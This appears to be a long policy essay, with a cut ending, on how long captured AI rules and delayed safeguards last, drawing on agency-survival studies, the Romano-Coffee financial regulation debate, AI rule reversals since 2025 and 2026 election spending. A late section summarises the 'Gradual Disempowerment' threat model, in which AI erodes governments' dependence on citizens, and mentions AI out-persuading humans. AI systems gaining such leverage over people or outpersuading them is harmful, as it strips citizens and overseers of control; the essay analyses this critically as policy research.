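Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them come to regret. In a second example, 90 of the 100 voters expect a small gain on average, but 70 end up worse off. Once the reform is in place, those 70 learn that it hurt them and can vote to reverse it. Voters who reject a good reform don't learn what they missed, so over time uncertainty favors the status quo.

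Fernandez and Rodrik developed the idea to explain trade policy. Authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of business in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on their article in the same journal, adds that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it. By the same reasoning, the repeal of a captured rule might be quite durable.

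Repealing an AI licensing law would benefit companies that don't exist yet and workers who can't tell which of those companies would hire them, so the coalition for repeal would be weak. But the same weakness protects any status quo, including one with no safeguard, so it gives no reason to think that a captured rule is harder to undo than a delay in adopting safeguards.

### How long agencies and programs survive

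These models explain why a captured rule could last but don't predict how long. The best long-run data are on government agencies, and the two best-known studies seem to contradict each other.

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) checked which US federal agencies from 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 15% had disappeared, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) studied 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

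Much of the disagreement between Kaufman and Lewis comes from how they chose their agencies. Kaufman's method misses every agency created after 1923 that ended before 1973, and he covered only the executive departments, which contain many of the oldest functions of government. Boin and colleagues note that he readily admitted a bias toward continuity. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he included those that lasted only a short time.

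Lewis's count has a problem that matters more for captured rules, which is that an agency's rules can stay in force after the agency is abolished. He treats an agency as terminated if it lost its name, its location and its old set of functions, even if staff and some duties carried on elsewhere. He says the functions usually move to another agency, and that the federal government rarely gives up an authority established by law. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and trucking, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board.

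His findings about causes are more useful. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. If the same holds for rules, a captured AI statute would outlast a captured executive order.

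Boin and colleagues repeated the exercise for 63 organizations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, but 20 of them, almost a third, lasted at least 50, and few ended in between. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Of those that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress, the same party that had set them up, which fits poorly with the idea that new parties abolish old agencies.

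Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, estimate that an agency is at greatest risk of termination about five years after its creation. Their explanation resembles option value theory. Politicians can't easily undo terminating an agency, and replacing it is expensive, so they wait until they have seen enough failures to be sure. The reasoning that leads a legislature to delay an AI statute can thus also lead it to delay repealing a bad one.

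Federal programs also seem less durable than their reputation suggests. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that Congress often restructures or ends them, especially when its party makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that passed them. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the study covered all 2,059 programs that began between 1971 and 2003, and program terminations spiked during Ronald Reagan's first year as president. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead reached a similar conclusion about laws in *Congress in Reverse* (2020), a history of congressional repeals since Reconstruction. They found that repeal is most likely when a united party takes over after a long time in the minority.

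None of this work separates captured rules from the rest, and an agency may administer hundreds of rules, some captured and some not. Programs typically need money every year, which gives Congress a regular occasion to cut them, while a rule that shuts out competitors costs the Treasury almost nothing. Most of these studies also attribute endings to changes in party control. A captured rule could well survive such a change when a partisan program would not, because the industry that profits from the rule can support politicians in both parties.

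A paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, which Cowen (2023) publicized in *Persistence in policy*, deals better with the objection that Coate and Morris raised. Freitas-Groff compared state policies that narrowly passed in referendums with those that narrowly failed. The two groups had almost equal support at the time, so later differences between them probably come from the vote itself. He studied more than 800 policies going back to 1900 and found that passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force decades later by over 40 percentage points.

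That is strong evidence that early decisions stick, but it isn't evidence about capture, because voters rather than lobbyists decided these questions and the policies covered many subjects. Policies that narrowly fail also often stay out of law for decades, which should worry anyone who expects to pass a safeguard on the second attempt.

### Four protected industries

Well-known cases of industry protection have lasted much longer than the average agency.

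| Regime | Began | What happened | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for American-built and American-owned ships | 1920 | Still in force a century later | Over 100 years |
| Federal support for sugar growers | 1934 | Lapsed in 1974, then returned within a few years | About 90 years, with a gap |
| ICC | 1887 | Abolished in 1995 | 108 years |
| Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) | 1938 | Abolished in 1985 | 47 years |

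The sugar program shows why a rule's expiry shouldn't automatically count as a reversal. Congress let the program expire when world prices were very high and growers hardly needed it, but the support came back after prices fell. A researcher who stopped looking in 1975 would have recorded the expiry as a successful repeal.

The table overstates how long the two agencies' harmful rules lasted. Congress opened the airline business to new entrants in 1978, seven years before it closed the CAB, so the limits on airline entry lasted about 40 years. Federal limits on entry to trucking lasted 45 years, from 1935 until they largely ended in 1980.

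We can't generalize from these lifespans to all captured rules. Scholars study the Jones Act and the CAB partly because they lasted so long, and a captured rule that Congress repealed after three years would have attracted little attention. Even the CAB does not meet Carpenter and Moss's strict test for proving capture.

### What made deregulation possible

The end of airline and trucking controls is still the best evidence that a legislature can defeat an industry that profits from regulation. Stigler's theory gave little reason to expect it, because travelers and shippers were many and poorly organized, while airlines, trucking companies and the truckers' union had a lot to lose.

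The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk explained how it happened in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). Economists of different political views had come to agree that the controls raised prices and protected inefficient firms. Politicians with different goals could use that conclusion. Gerald Ford wanted less government, Edward Kennedy wanted cheaper fares for consumers, and Jimmy Carter wanted to bring down inflation. Regulators then began to loosen the rules on their own, most famously under the economist Alfred Kahn at the CAB. By the time Congress voted, firms could no longer count on the old protection even if they defeated the bill. The airlines were also divided, since United, the largest, had come to favor deregulation.

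Reformers also had unusually clear evidence. The CAB had no authority over airlines that flew within a single state, and those in California and Texas charged much less than regulated carriers on comparable routes. Voters and politicians could see the alternative in practice, so they faced much less of the uncertainty in Fernandez and Rodrik's model.

Trucking companies had bought and sold their operating rights for decades and carried them on their books as assets. In 1980 Congress made those rights nearly worthless, and the companies had to write them off. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Tullock's trap.

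Some of these conditions could recur with AI. Companies already disagree about regulation, and a captured rule that favored one business model would give companies with other models a reason to attack it. Agreement among experts would be harder to get. Airlines were a mature industry, and economists had spent well over a decade comparing fares before Congress acted. AI may change before anyone has finished measuring a rule's effects on it. Comparisons like those in California and Texas would also be impossible if a captured federal rule overrode every state's approach. And regulators can begin deregulating on their own only if the statute lets them relax their rules, as it did the CAB.

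### A plausible range

A reasonable estimate is that a captured AI rule would take 5 to 50 years to undo once a legislature has put it into statute. The lower figure is based on the age at which Carpenter and Lewis find agencies most at risk of being abolished, and on the many New Deal bodies that disappeared within their first 12 years. The upper figure is slightly more than the 40 to 45 years that airline and trucking controls lasted. Rules that create a saleable license or lead firms to invest heavily belong toward the upper end, while reporting duties that few firms profit from belong toward the lower end. A rule can also last more than 50 years, as the Jones Act has.

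The evidence for these figures is weak. Nobody has measured how long captured rules last in a representative sample. The lower figure is based on agencies, most of which have never been accused of being captured, and the upper one on rules that became famous partly because they lasted so long. Almost all the evidence is American. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and found the highest average rates in the US federal government, so agencies and rules may last longer in other countries. The range also leaves out the possibility that a captured rule itself makes AI companies much more powerful, which would delay repeal further.

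Even so, captured rules are not necessarily permanent, since Congress has ended some of the most entrenched ones. The speed of repeal is less reassuring, because even five years is a long time at the pace of progress Salib describes.

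## Do rules that restrain an industry last as long as rules that favour it?

Limits on entry to the airline and trucking businesses lasted 40 years or more, and the companies they protected defended them for most of that time. But a safeguard costs its industry money, so the companies it governs have a reason to weaken it. If they usually succeed, a legislature that acts early will get less protection than it expects. The quick repeal of safeguards would also be weak evidence of how easily a legislature could repeal a captured rule.

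The fullest debate on this question concerns US financial law. Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that laws passed in a crisis are hasty and hard to revise, so they should expire unless Congress renews them. Coffee (2012), a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that the financial industry gradually weakens reforms once the public stops paying attention.

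### Hasty laws that stay in force

Romano argues that in a crisis, voters and the press want action, and a politician who hopes for reelection can't wait until somebody has worked out what went wrong. Congress therefore turns to proposals that advocates have already prepared. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required auditors to vouch for public companies' internal financial controls. Congress took the idea from a 1991 banking law, and Romano says nobody analyzed whether it would suit companies of every size.

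Congress also leaves much of the work to agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and agencies had missed 104 of the deadlines by the law's first anniversary. Romano doubts that Congress delegated so much in order to learn more before deciding. Delegation lets politicians take credit if a law works and blame the agency if it doesn't.

More time and expertise might not have helped much either. Central bankers and regulators spent years negotiating the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Romano argues that they encouraged banks around the world to hold mortgages and mortgage-backed securities, which then collapsed in the financial crisis that began in 2007. She attributes this partly to political bargaining and partly to banks changing their behavior in response to each rule, which can quickly turn a sensible rule into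 a bad one.

Congress is slow to fix its mistakes because a repeal has to get through both chambers and past the president. It took decades to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial from investment banking, 11 years to make fairly small changes to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's audit requirement.

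Firms that dislike a rule may not try to remove it. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes the law professors Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein, who call legislation a "one-way regulatory ratchet." Firms learn to live with the extra cost, and lobbying for repeal also costs money. Even Michael Oxley, a sponsor of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, admitted that it was excessive in some respects but didn't expect Congress to revisit it.

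Romano calls this ratchet an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, the postscript to her essay. Romano (2024) later looked for it in the volume of regulatory text over more than 80 years and found lasting growth, with large increases around financial crises and an especially sharp one after 2010. She warns that counting text can miss deregulation through lax enforcement, which is a serious limitation here because lax enforcement is a large part of Coffee's account.

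### Reforms that wear away

Coffee argues that the public can win only during a crisis. Investors are numerous and scattered, so they normally lose to a smaller, richer and better-organized industry. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organize on investors' behalf. Once the crisis passes, agencies implement the new law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually cuts it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve."

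Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, have the least political support. They tend to reduce lending, which may reduce employment, so even the groups that usually speak for investors may side with the banks. Gould and Van Loo (2025) see a similar problem in getting such laws passed. Congress tends to pass too few laws to prevent financial crises, because the firms that would bear the cost mobilize against them and uncertainty about future harm gives opponents an easy argument.

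By 2018 Coffee could look back on eight years of Dodd-Frank. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes several ways in which a restraint can fail without a full repeal:

- Agencies drafted elaborate rules on incentive pay in finance and never adopted any.
- A business lobby sued over a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors, and a court struck it down.
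- Regulators relaxed the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account.
- Congress raised the size at which a bank faces the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

Coffee thinks the remaining rules are clearly better than what came before, and that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low. He doesn't claim that the industry gutted the act.

He also asks why Dodd-Frank was weakened within a few years when the securities laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century with little change. One of his answers is that the crash of 1929 produced more vivid villains, and the reforms more closely matched what they had done. After Bernard Madoff's fraud, nobody could have campaigned to repeal the regulation of mutual funds, but hardly any voters care what leverage ratio a large bank should have.

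### The same facts read two ways

Coffee and Romano both use the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule as evidence. Coffee thinks that flaws in reform laws usually disappear quickly, noting that the accounting oversight board relaxed this rule for smaller companies within a few years. Romano answers that real relief took eight years and an act of Congress, and that the board acted largely because Congress was pressing it. They hardly disagree about the events, and whether eight years is quick depends on how much the rule costs in the meantime.

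Romano also argues that Coffee contradicts himself, because agencies that business controls can't also be repairing the flaws in the laws they carry out. But such agencies could still repair flaws that cost business money. An industry that presses for relief will get rid of some pointless burdens and some useful ones, but it has no reason to press for the removal of a mistake that benefits it, such as a captured rule.

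Romano and Coffee disagree more deeply about who keeps lobbying once a crisis is over. Coffee claims specifically that nobody has a strong interest in lobbying for safer banks. Romano says that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers never stop lobbying, and that businesses often oppose one another, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She cites a list of the biggest campaign donors between 1989 and 2014, on which nine of the top 15 were unions and three were corporations. The list doesn't show what any of them wanted from financial regulation, so it doesn't refute Coffee's claim. Romano herself objects that a study Coffee relies on adds up lobbying money without separating it by issue, and her list has the same weakness.

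Whether an expiry date would help or hurt an industry depends on who lobbies in normal times. According to Romano, Coffee thinks the industry would capture the review before a renewal. Romano expects the opposite, because congressional hearings attract more press coverage than agency decisions. She also notes that when states began reviewing their agencies under laws that set expiry dates in the 1970s, they closed some but no major ones.

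Her own evidence about vetoes complicates the proposal, though. An industry that wants to repeal a safeguard now has to win over both chambers and the president. If the safeguard expired by default, the industry would need only one of them to block its renewal. Reformers would have the same advantage against a captured rule.

### What the longer record supports

McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, compared the two theories with US history and found the evidence too weak to decide between them. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people who think lightly regulated finance works well see a loosened rule as a correction, while people who think it is unstable see the same change as erosion. McDonnell leans toward a middle view, in which governments regulate too much after a crash and too little during a boom, but get the average about right.

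McDonnell finds evidence on both sides. Regulators loosened Glass-Steagall long before Congress repealed it in 1999, and they let new products such as credit default swaps grow with hardly any rules, so the date of a repeal can make a restraint look more durable than it was. But far more financial regulation was in force just before Dodd-Frank than before the New Deal, and the Federal Reserve and federal deposit insurance, both responses to crises, have lasted. McDonnell calls the JOBS Act of 2012 a striking counterexample to his own theory because it loosened securities law so soon after a crash.

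The Banking Act of 1933, which included Glass-Steagall, allows a rough comparison because it both restrained and sheltered banks. It kept ordinary banks out of most securities business. It also led to Regulation Q, which capped the interest they could pay on deposits and so limited how hard they had to compete for savers. Congress decided in 1980 to phase out most of the caps, which were gone by 1986, after about 50 years. The separation of ordinary banking from securities business remained law for 66 years, but the Federal Reserve undid much of it during the 1980s.

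The two rules therefore lost their force at about the same time. New competitors were one reason. In the 1970s money market funds began to offer savers better returns than banks could. Savings and loan associations could have asked Congress to restrict the funds, but as McDonnell recounts, they asked for freedom from their own limits instead. An industry will sometimes give up a protection that has stopped working. The comparison is imperfect, because the separation also protected securities firms from competition by banks.

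The Bubble Act of 1720 restrained an industry and favored one of its members. Parliament passed it to stop companies from forming without a royal charter. According to Coffee, the South Sea Company, whose shares were at the center of that year's bubble, supported the act to eliminate competitors. The ban lasted until the Industrial Revolution, when railroad promoters needed to raise huge amounts of capital.

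Other scholars dispute some of Romano's or Coffee's assumptions. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) denies that financial laws mostly follow crises or that Congress usually passes them in haste. *After Dodd-Frank* rejects the view that powerful businesses subverted a well-meant reform while agencies were carrying it out.

Rules that restrain an industry seem able to remain law about as long as rules that favour it, but they probably lose force sooner, because agencies can delay or weaken them without a vote. This judgment is based on a few cases from one industry, mostly in one country.

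### AI rules since 2025

AI law is a more recent case, and so far it seems to fit Coffee's account better than Romano's. Governments have revoked, postponed or narrowed several AI rules faster than Congress cut back Dodd-Frank.

| Rule | Start | What happened | Effect on the industry's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Lighter |
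| US reporting rule for advanced models | Proposed September 2024 | The government abandoned it | Lighter |
| US export rule on chips and model weights | January 2025 | The Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 | Lighter, with a replacement promised |
| Colorado AI Act | Signed May 2024 | The legislature postponed it in August 2025 and later revised it | Lighter |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Act in force August 2024 | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | Lighter, but with new bans |

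President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have made such reports a regular duty, but it was still a proposal when the order ended.

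The export rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, lasted even less time. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain closed models (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves). Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced the rescission on May 13, two days before some compliance requirements were due to begin. The department also told its officials not to enforce the rule.

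A new administration can undo executive actions like these without Congress. They ended soon after the presidency changed parties, as Lewis's findings about agencies would suggest.

Legislatures have backed away from AI statutes too. Colorado's act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire or lend to. The legislature delayed the act from February to June 2026 and later revised it.

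The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, and most of these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force six days earlier, on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Coffee thought that financial reforms had survived better in Europe because no single party or election can take control of the EU, which makes it harder for lobbyists to reverse a law there. The AI Act fits this part of his theory poorly, because the EU postponed some of the act's main duties less than two years after it came into force.

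Another part of Coffee's theory fits the evidence better. The Omnibus also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The EU acted against harms that anyone can picture while it delayed duties that few voters have heard of, much as his contrast between Madoff and leverage ratios would suggest. If the pattern holds, safeguards against rare disasters will be among the easiest to weaken, at least until a disaster happens.

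As with the Sarbanes-Oxley audit, it is hard to say whether the EU was correcting a mistake or giving in to industry. The European Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. That is a good reason to postpone a duty, but many companies would have wanted the delay anyway.

### Preemption and the new state laws

The AI industry has also lost some fights. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart. Still, a Congress controlled by one party passed up a chance to reduce the industry's duties nationwide.

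Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill later that year, and failed again. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a draft preemption statute. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and by early October 2026 Congress had not passed a statute overriding them.

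Meanwhile, states were adding duties for AI developers. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in the same period. No AI catastrophe had forced these states to act, so safeguards don't always need the kind of crisis that Romano and Coffee describe. California's example also shows that lawmakers can pass a safeguard soon after an earlier attempt fails.

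Legislators made concessions to achieve that success. SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and for the ability to shut a model down. The New York legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law caps them at $1 million. Coffee describes industries that weaken a law after it is enacted, but much of the weakening here happened before the laws were enacted. That may make them more durable, since companies have less to gain by attacking them. It is too early to tell with New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

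### Why quick reversals are little comfort about capture

The fate of the executive order and the Colorado act shows that governments can undo an AI rule within months. But most of the reversals since 2025 removed or delayed costs for the AI industry, and many companies welcomed them. To undo a captured rule, a government would have to take something away from firms that want to keep it, and none of these reversals is a clear case of that. They are therefore weak evidence that capture is no great danger, though advocates of early rules might cite them for that purpose.

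The 2023 order's main reporting duty applied only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, so it burdened the leading companies rather than their small rivals. That weakens the case some critics would make that the order was a captured rule because reporting duties protect large developers from small ones. These critics would also need the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require. If they were right, the order's revocation would be the missing example of a captured rule being undone.

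Most of the reversals also came before companies had to comply with the main duties, so few companies had spent much on compliance or reorganized their business around the rule. By Coate and Morris's reasoning, a captured rule that had been in force for ten years would be much harder to repeal.

The record on safeguards is more directly relevant, and it weakens the case for acting early. A legislature can pass a safeguard early and still not have it in force when people need it. The EU, for example, delayed most of its duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months.

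A federal preemption statute could one day provide the missing test. If Congress overrode the state laws and put few or no duties in their place, AI companies would have a protection worth defending, and states could no longer try stricter rules. To remove that protection, a later Congress would have to overcome opposition from the companies that benefited from it. The Senate's July 2025 vote is only weak evidence that Congress could do so, because senators were refusing companies a new benefit rather than taking away an existing one.

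## Could delayed safeguards be blocked for good?

California enacted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, so a safeguard that fails once can pass later. The case for acting early rests on the stronger claim that companies or others will eventually be able to block every further attempt. Nobody has seen that happen with AI, so the evidence has to come from how industries block rules now, how earlier blocks ended, and whether AI would take away the means of ending them.

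### Callander's race

Callander describes the regulation of a new technology as a race between policymakers and a growing interest group. The more people use the technology, the faster they learn about its harms, but use also makes the industry bigger, and a bigger industry can deliver more votes to politicians who need them. The government may therefore discover the right rule only after the industry has become strong enough to block it. Adoption in Callander's account starts out reversible and becomes less so as the industry grows, whereas in Gans's model AI adoption is either reversible or irreversible from the outset.

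How quickly that happens depends on how well an industry can turn its size into votes. Callander names four factors: how many voters work in the industry or its supply chain, how much the public sympathizes with it, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system gives them weight. A very rich industry can still be weak on the other three.

Companies also tend to know more than the government about the harms of their products. In separate work, Callander and Li found that a policymaker will struggle to get this information from firms that hope to profit, and that competition makes it harder. The first companies in a market may also lobby for technical standards that suit their own designs. Later entrants then have a reason to copy those designs, so a safer alternative might never be fairly tested.

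Callander's chapter is a five-page sketch of an argument and gives no estimates of how fast any of this happens. The best time to act depends heavily on those speeds. Suppose that over ten years the chance that a government knows the right rule rises steadily from zero to 100%, while the chance that it can still pass one falls steadily from 100% to zero. If the two are independent, the chance of both peaks at 25% after five years and falls to zero by the tenth. But if the chance of passing a rule falls only to 50%, the chance of both keeps rising and reaches 50% in the tenth year. A government that cared only about getting the right rule in the end should then wait. Both cases fit Callander's description, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

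### Lobbying, money and the 2026 elections

Most ways of blocking an AI rule are open to any large industry, which can lobby, fund campaigns, point to the jobs it provides and threaten to leave. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that figure depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's president also warned at a panel that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Such pressure doesn't always work. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

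Companies can also put pressure on enforcement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the report, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026, so if the lawyers slowed the case, they didn't end it.

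The 2026 midterm elections were the biggest test yet of AI money's influence on elections. Two networks of political committees spent heavily on opposite sides. Leading the Future's funders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Public First's backers include Anthropic. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

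| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

The win rates don't measure influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looks at competitive races and finds that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve called. But those figures combine the two industries, and most of the money that went to losing campaigns was the more than $64 million that the crypto industry spent on one Senate race in Ohio. The strong national swing to the Democrats would also have defeated many of these candidates, whoever had paid for their advertisements.

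A few individual races are more informative. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. After that race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. In South Carolina, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million in support from the anti-regulation side. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that Trump had carried the state by 18 points. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House. Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, came out in favor of state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him.

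Of the factors on Callander's list, the AI industry has plenty of money but little public sympathy. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. The industry is also divided, which makes it harder for companies to act as one interest group.

The elections were strong evidence that AI companies can't pick the Congress they want, but blocking a bill takes much less than that. A federal bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then get past the president. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in the new Congress. So even after losing an election, the industry can stop a bill if it has 41 senators on its side, or a sympathetic president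 and just over a third of either chamber.

### How long earlier blocks lasted

Industries have delayed safeguards for decades before. The starting dates below are partly a matter of choice, since scientists often raised concerns earlier.

| Safeguard in the US | Official warning or proposal | Binding rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes | 1964 | 2009 | 45 years |
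| Federal limits on lead in gasoline | 1925 | 1973 | 48 years |
| Regulation of most privately traded derivatives | 1998 | 2010 | 12 years |

The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The next year, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs and barred states from requiring a stronger one there. When the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2000. Congress didn't give the FDA that authority until 2009, after the industry had weakened. A paralegal at a law firm that worked for a tobacco company had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which reached the press in 1994. State governments had sued over the cost of treating smokers and won a settlement worth more than $200 billion. The share of adults who smoked had also fallen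 by about half since 1965. Even then, Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported the law, which rivals nicknamed the Marlboro Monopoly Act.

The United States restricted leaded gasoline mainly because another industry needed lead-free fuel. Workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, and the Surgeon General called a conference the following year. Sales stopped for a while, then resumed after an official committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next four decades, much of the research on the additive's safety came from scientists paid by the industry. In the 1970s carmakers turned to catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet new exhaust limits. The Environmental Protection Agency began to limit lead in 1973, and a full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

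In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the agency that oversees futures markets, asked whether it should regulate private derivatives contracts. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission all opposed her, and Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation in 2000. Eight years later, contracts of this kind nearly destroyed the insurer AIG, and Congress then reversed its position in the Dodd-Frank Act.

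In all three cases, it would have been wrong to predict that safeguards would never come. The delays also overlap almost entirely with the 5 to 50 years that a captured rule might take to undo. If AI companies are no better at blocking safeguards than tobacco and oil companies were, there is little historical reason to call delay permanent and capture temporary.

The three cases can't rule out a permanent block, though, because their outcomes are already known, while a safeguard that companies are still blocking could pass next year or never. For example, Congress has never put a general price on carbon dioxide emissions, 38 years after the climate scientist James Hansen told senators that global warming had begun.

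A law can also arrive too late for the people it was meant to protect. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report. Later laws could end the delay but couldn't undo most of the harm it caused. In some cases, the risk of such irreversible harm is enough to justify acting early against a severe threat, even if we don't assume the delay would last forever.

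### When governments no longer need people

Each of these blocks ended because people outside the industry still had power over it, such as judges, voters, carmakers and an employee who could copy documents. For a block to be permanent, outsiders would have to lose that power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might cause this without a sudden leap in its abilities or a plan to seize control.

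Kulveit and colleagues begin with why governments serve their citizens at all. Elections are one reason, but they think governments' dependence on people may matter more. Citizens pay taxes, serve in the army and the police, and staff the offices that carry out the law. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. The historian Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this dependence helped push states to become more responsive to the people they ruled.

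AI could weaken a government's dependence on its citizens in several ways at once. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue may come from AI profits rather than wages, and the government would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens' health, education or votes. If AI systems run surveillance and weapons, there will be fewer officers who could refuse an order. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Elections could continue while voters, and even politicians, lost much of their control over what the government did.

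Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop this even if they saw it coming. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use the money to influence policy and public opinion, and favorable policies would let them replace more workers. Governments would also have reasons to go along, since AI would make administration cheaper and a country that held back could fall behind its rivals.

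The government itself might block AI safeguards. A tobacco company had to persuade legislators to side with it against their own voters, but a government that depended on taxes from AI companies might need little persuading, because a strict safeguard would cut its own income. If it also relied on AI to pay benefits, draft rules and guard its borders, it couldn't easily shut down the systems it wanted to restrain.

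This argument is theoretical and gives no dates or probabilities. Its central condition is also a long way off, since in the data that Kulveit and colleagues cite, workers still receive about 60% of US national output, much as they have for a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

Their comparison with oil states also deserves some caution. They argue that governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens, but Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. If so, a government that depends on AI revenue won't necessarily stop listening to voters. The example also gives some support for building institutions before AI revenue arrives.

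### AI as a persuader

Researchers can test the persuasion part of this story now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) compared leading AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations.

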